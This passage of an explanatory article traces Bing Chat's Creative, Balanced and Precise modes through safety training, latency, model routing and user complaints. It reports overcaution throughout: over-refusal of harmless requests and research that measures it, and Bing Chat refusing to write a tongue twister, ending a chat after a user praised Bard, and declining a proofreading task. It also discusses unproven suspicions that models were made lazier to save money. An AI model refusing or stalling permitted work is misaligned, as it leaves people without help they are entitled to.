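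OpenAI changed what the training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them to get the reward:

r = h × s

Suppose someone asks a chemistry question whose answer could help a student or a poisoner. A full recipe might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its overall score would be 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, and might score 0.1 overall. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.6, so training pushes the model towards that.

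To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and had people compare their answers to 2,000 requests from ChatGPT users. The reviewers rated 90% of answers safe for the model trained with the new method and 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%. But in a separate automatic grading, the largest gain in helpfulness came on malicious requests, where a bare refusal scored lowest by definition and almost any advice counted as an improvement. The gain was small on harmless requests, which were Bing Chat's problem. Yuan and colleagues also think outright refusal was appropriate for early models such as GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat, at the time of GPT-4's 2023 launch.

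A team can also reduce over-refusal without retraining, as Parakhin did with his prompts. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Please refuse to answer me!* that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a real answer are still among its candidates for the next word. Their method compares the candidates' probabilities with and without an extreme safety instruction to find which words the instruction makes more likely, then raises or lowers the chance of a refusal accordingly. On average it cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35%, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. Parakhin's 3x figure came without a matching figure for malicious requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also measures both errors together, across many models. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods still explain little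 about why models reject harmless requests even when their training examples are labelled correctly.

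## Speed, model choice and complaints about quality

Speed and cost had already limited the length of conversations, and they also explain much of the difference between the three modes, including which models each mode used.

### Why Creative was slower

On 14 March 2023 Parakhin announced that all users now had a "large context" in Creative, the context being everything the model receives at once. Neowin's *New Bing Chat updates include large context in Creative tone mode* reports that someone asked him whether the limit was now 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. He declined to answer, joking that he didn't want to help the developers of Bard, Google's rival chatbot. OpenAI compares 128,000 tokens to 300 pages of text, so 32,000 would be about 75 pages and 8,000 about 19.

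Two days later Parakhin said that Creative would get faster but would probably always be somewhat slower than the other modes, because it wrote longer responses and had a larger context. These affect different parts of the wait. The model has to process the whole context before it can write anything, and engineers call this initial delay the time to first token. It then writes the answer piece by piece, so roughly

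total time = time to first token + number of words × time per word

If the model takes three seconds to start and then writes 20 words a second, a 60-word answer takes six seconds and a 300-word answer takes 18. A faster start would therefore cut a larger share of the total time in Balanced, which gives shorter answers, than in Creative.

Microsoft was also short of GPUs, the chips that run the models. In May Parakhin apologised for the delays and wrote that "we are not adding GPUs fast enough" to keep up with usage, Search Engine Roundtable reported. In June he announced "significant performance improvements", a new version of the prompt and several thousand more GPUs (Search Engine Roundtable, *Bing Chat Gets Significant Performance Improvements*, 2023).

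An outside test from that month supports him. In *This One Factor Could Kill Bing Chat*, the newsletter Synthedia timed Bing Chat in tests a week apart and compared it with two rivals, the search start-up Perplexity and Google's experimental AI search. The waits in the last column are calculated from the published averages.

| Service | Words per answer | Words per second of waiting | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
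| Bing Chat, 12 June | 82.0 | 3.2 | 26 seconds |
| Bing Chat, 19 June | 63.6 | 4.9 | 13 seconds |
| Perplexity | 163.2 | 22.2 | 7 seconds |
| Google | 101.6 | 23.1 | 4 seconds |

The wait for a Bing Chat answer halved in a week, but the answers also became 22% shorter. Even if the wait had been proportional to length, shorter answers would have cut it only from 26 seconds to 20, so at least half of the gain came from something else. The new chips, the new prompt and the software changes arrived at about the same time, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

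At the end of June Microsoft released a rebuilt system for what Parakhin called the "inner monologue", apparently the hidden step in which Bing Chat decided what to do before it answered. In a post quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Improves Efficiency & Reduces Latency Issues By 25%* (2023), he wrote that this cut the time to first token by about 25% and, "far more importantly", reduced spikes. Such spikes are hard to see in an average. If 95 out of 100 answers take five seconds and the other five take a minute, the average is under eight seconds, but a regular user will soon have to wait a minute.

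### Several models behind Balanced

Bing Chat's answers were expensive to produce in any mode. In August 2023 a user suggested that Bing Chat did better than GPT-4 alone, and Parakhin agreed that it was "outperforming according to our measurements", which he didn't publish. He attributed this to retrieval, the searches that gave the model material. Microsoft also sold retrieval to other companies, but only a few had bought it. Search Engine Roundtable quotes him explaining that it was "pretty pricey" because each answer needed "multiple model calls + Search calls".

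Using a cheaper model wherever it is good enough saves money. On 21 August Parakhin wrote that Creative and Precise ran entirely on GPT-4, while Balanced was "a combination of several models including GPT-4". According to The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes*, Microsoft also used its own Turing language models in Bing.

Parakhin didn't explain how Balanced divided the work between models. In a common arrangement, a small program called a router estimates how difficult each question is and picks a model. A question about the capital of Australia goes to the small model, which only has to find "Canberra" in the search results. A question about whether to lease a car for two years or buy one and resell it goes to GPT-4, because the answer depends on several prices and a calculation. GPT-4 takes longer to answer, but most users don't have to wait for it.

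Routing can reduce the average wait a lot. Synthedia found that ChatGPT took 41.3 seconds on average with GPT-4 and 6.1 seconds with the older GPT-3.5. If a router sent 70% of questions to a model as fast as GPT-3.5 and the rest to GPT-4, the average would be about 17 seconds. The risk is that the router sends a hard question to the small model. "Is a return ticket cheaper if I miss one trip in five?" is short and looks easy, but it needs arithmetic. A small model might answer it fluently and wrongly, and the user couldn't tell that the answer hadn't come from GPT-4.

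The models could also have shared the work on a single answer. By March 2024, Microsoft had moved to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. Parakhin said that month that Balanced used it only in certain cases, often for "the inner monologue", according to Thurrott. GPT-4 Turbo might then plan the searches for both the Canberra question and the car question, and a smaller model might write both answers. The Canberra answer would hardly suffer, but the smaller model could still get the car calculation wrong after a good plan. Balanced may have worked differently in August 2023.

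MSPoweruser wrote in November 2023 that Balanced used GPT-3.5 "instead of the more advanced GPT-4", and CentrumXP repeated the claim. In the posts they quoted, Parakhin didn't say that Balanced used GPT-3.5 or that it didn't use GPT-4, and his August post contradicts the second claim. GPT-3.5 may have been one of the "several models", but he didn't name the others.

He wrote his August post while Liu and colleagues were testing the modes on questions about dietary supplements. Balanced was as accurate as Precise on those questions, so the cheaper mixture did not visibly reduce accuracy there.

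### Did users choose speed?

On 29 November 2023, two days after estimating how many people used each mode, Parakhin gave his interpretation: "It's more about people valuing speed more than many realize."

Balanced was also the default, though, so very different behaviour could produce the same shares. His upper estimate of 70% for Balanced could mean that every user chose a mode deliberately and 70% preferred that one. But Balanced would also reach 70% if 55% of users never touched the selector and the other 45% split evenly, with 15% of all users choosing each mode. In that case, users would have shown no preference for the fast mode.

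The design of the menu mattered too. Endicott reports in *GPT-4 Turbo is on the way to Microsoft Copilot* that when a user couldn't find Precise that month, Parakhin assumed they were on a phone and told them to tap three dots and then "Show All Tones". Precise matched Creative's share despite this extra step, so it would probably have had a larger share if its button had been as visible. Parakhin doesn't mention any test of his explanation, though Microsoft could have run one by giving randomly chosen new users Creative or Precise as the default and counting how many switched to Balanced.

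A later case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows that the share of users on a setting can be a misleading measure of what they want. In March 2026 the company lowered the default "effort" setting in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high that the program seemed frozen. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default in April after users said they would rather have more intelligence by default and choose less effort for simple tasks, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

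Anyone looking only at the usage shares would have concluded that most of these programmers wanted speed. The people who complained may not have been typical, though, and programmers will often wait longer for working code than people will for a search result. Parakhin may have been right about Bing's users, but his figures are weak evidence.

### Complaints in August and September 2023

In August 2023 Windows Latest reported that users had noticed a decline in Bing Chat's quality over several weeks. Bing Chat's writing tool in Microsoft's Edge browser refused to compose a tongue twister because the result might be harmful. The chatbot also ended a conversation after the reporter told it that Bard was better. One user asked it to proofread an email in their third language and got a list of other tools instead. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company monitored feedback and would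 use it to improve the product, but gave no cause and didn't address whether quality had fallen.

Most of these examples are refusals or ended conversations, so they could have come from stricter safety settings with no change in the model's ability. The email case is also weak evidence of a lasting decline, because the chatbot did the proofreading after the user marked down its replies and started again. A more reliable test would be to send Bing Chat the same few hundred requests every week, several times each, and count the failures. Without such a record, it is hard to tell a real decline from a run of bad luck that people have started to notice and share.

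In late September Parakhin announced "a pretty big update" to Precise with "no new features, just better answers". He joked that a few people had noticed and were saying "Creative has gotten worse - now even Precise is better". Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that Precise still ran on GPT-4, so the improvement must have come from a change Microsoft had made to the model or to the system around it.

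The joke reflects a real problem with user reports. People who switch between modes notice the difference between them, which can widen either because one mode improved or because the other got worse. Parakhin knew what his team had released, so he was better able to tell which had happened. But he published no scores for either mode, and an update to Precise doesn't rule out a decline in Creative.

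### GPT-4 Turbo and "perceived intelligence"

In November 2023 users asked when Bing Chat, by then called Copilot, would get GPT-4 Turbo. Search Engine Roundtable's *GPT-4 Turbo Coming To Microsoft Copilot / Bing Chat* (2023) quotes Parakhin's answer that the new model already beat ordinary GPT-4 on "perceived intelligence", which he described as an internal metric of "how smart the system feels when you talk to it". But the team still had "a few kinks in Math and Coding" to fix.

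A model can improve on such a metric while getting worse at coding, because the metric covers many kinds of conversation. Suppose 10% of the rated conversations involve maths or code, and the old model scores 70 both on those and on the rest. If the new model scores 55 on maths and code and 76 on everything else, its overall score rises to 73.9. Most users would be happier, but programmers would have good reason to complain.

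The way people judge answers could add to the effect. A program with one wrong comparison sign can look as clever as a correct one, and a rater who doesn't run it may score both the same. Parakhin didn't explain how his team measured perceived intelligence, so it is unclear whether anyone ran the code. Outside tests pointed to the weakness he acknowledged. In December, The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reported benchmarks in which GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer coding problems than its predecessor and often needed a second try.

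The new model also had an economic advantage. Parakhin wrote that its higher throughput would let Microsoft serve more users or run its data centres "less 'hot'", which would shorten waits. Queues explain why. In the simplest textbook model, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

T = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests a machine can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 10 and λ = 9, the average is one second. Raising capacity by a fifth, to 12, cuts it to a third of a second. Real data centres are more complicated, but they too slow down sharply when nearly full.

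In *Celebrating the first year of Copilot with significant new innovations* (2023), published on 5 December, Microsoft promised to introduce GPT-4 Turbo widely "in the coming weeks". It was also developing a code interpreter to make calculations and programming more accurate by letting the chatbot compute answers instead of predicting them. Free users got the new model on 12 March 2024, more than three months later. In a post reprinted by Neowin (2024), Parakhin said this came "after quite some work" and that the hardest part had been making sure that nothing got worse across Copilot's many uses. Paying users could switch back to the old model, which helped programmers if the new one made their work harder.

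### Laziness and hidden faults

By late 2023 ChatGPT users were complaining that GPT-4 had become "lazy", giving incomplete answers, especially when they asked for code. Parakhin does not appear to have addressed these complaints directly in any surviving post. OpenAI acknowledged them in December, writing that "model behavior can be unpredictable". The company said it hadn't updated GPT-4 Turbo since 11 November, but that a fault might affect only some requests and take a long time to notice. In February 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model "should now be much less lazy", according to Fortune (2024).

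Some users suspected that companies were saving money. Semafor noted that shorter answers reduced OpenAI's costs when it was short of capacity, but found no evidence of a deliberate strategy. Parakhin's remarks about GPUs make the same suspicion natural for Bing Chat, but a motive to save money doesn't establish that his team secretly weakened a mode. He was also open about the cheaper mixture of models in Balanced.

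Users can also notice a real decline but mistake its cause. In August and September 2025, they reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to bugs and stated in *Model output quality* (2025) that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. The second was a misconfiguration that corrupted the model's output. The third was an error in the software that translates the model's code for Google's chips. The reports seemed to contradict one another because each fault had different symptoms and affected different users.

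A company's own tests can miss a decline as well. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction. Something similar could have happened in Bing Chat, where each mode had its own prompt and the team changed prompts often. Microsoft's August 2023 reply is too vague to show whether the company looked for such a fault.

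### The end of the modes

Microsoft withdrew the three modes gradually in 2024. On 26 March, it told organisations using the business version of Copilot that it would move the style selector into a settings menu (Microsoft, 2024). It completed the move around early May, and users were still supposed to have a choice of styles. But on 19 May, people on Microsoft's support forum reported that only Balanced remained in Edge. One user got the other modes back by resetting the browser, but only for a few days (*Why does Copilot's conversation style option leave only "more Balanced" ?*, 2024).

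On 31 July, Microsoft employee Patti Cofano explained in another forum thread, *Copilot chat "Styles" missing* (2024), that the company was "removing the need for users to select a tone" to make Copilot simpler. Users could ask for a tone in their message instead. In the thread *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*, a user passed on Microsoft support's fuller explanation that Copilot itself should choose the right model for each conversation. Another user, who paid for Copilot, replied that it kept choosing the wrong one.

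Asking for a precise answer doesn't necessarily restore Precise mode. The request can change the wording and length of a reply, but Precise also had its own training and ran entirely on GPT-4. Unless the system switched models in response, the user would get a reply in the style of Precise from a different model.

Microsoft relaunched Copilot on 1 October 2024 with what it called "more digestible, speedy and fluent answers". It also introduced Think Deeper in *An AI companion for everyone* (2024), an experimental feature that took more time over difficult questions and was at first available only to some paying users. Users complained again. One quoted in Windows Central's *The new Copilot AI experience makes it difficult for Microsoft* listed the modes among the losses and added that "answers are dumber". Microsoft told GeekWire that it had tested the new version thoroughly, but also listed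 better chat responses among its improvements since the launch.

By July 2026, the menu in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace chatbot, offered Auto, Quick Response and Think Deeper, according to Collab365's *Copilot Chat model picker swaps GPT names*. Users could now see from the names that they were choosing between speed and depth, which had not been clear from the name "Balanced".
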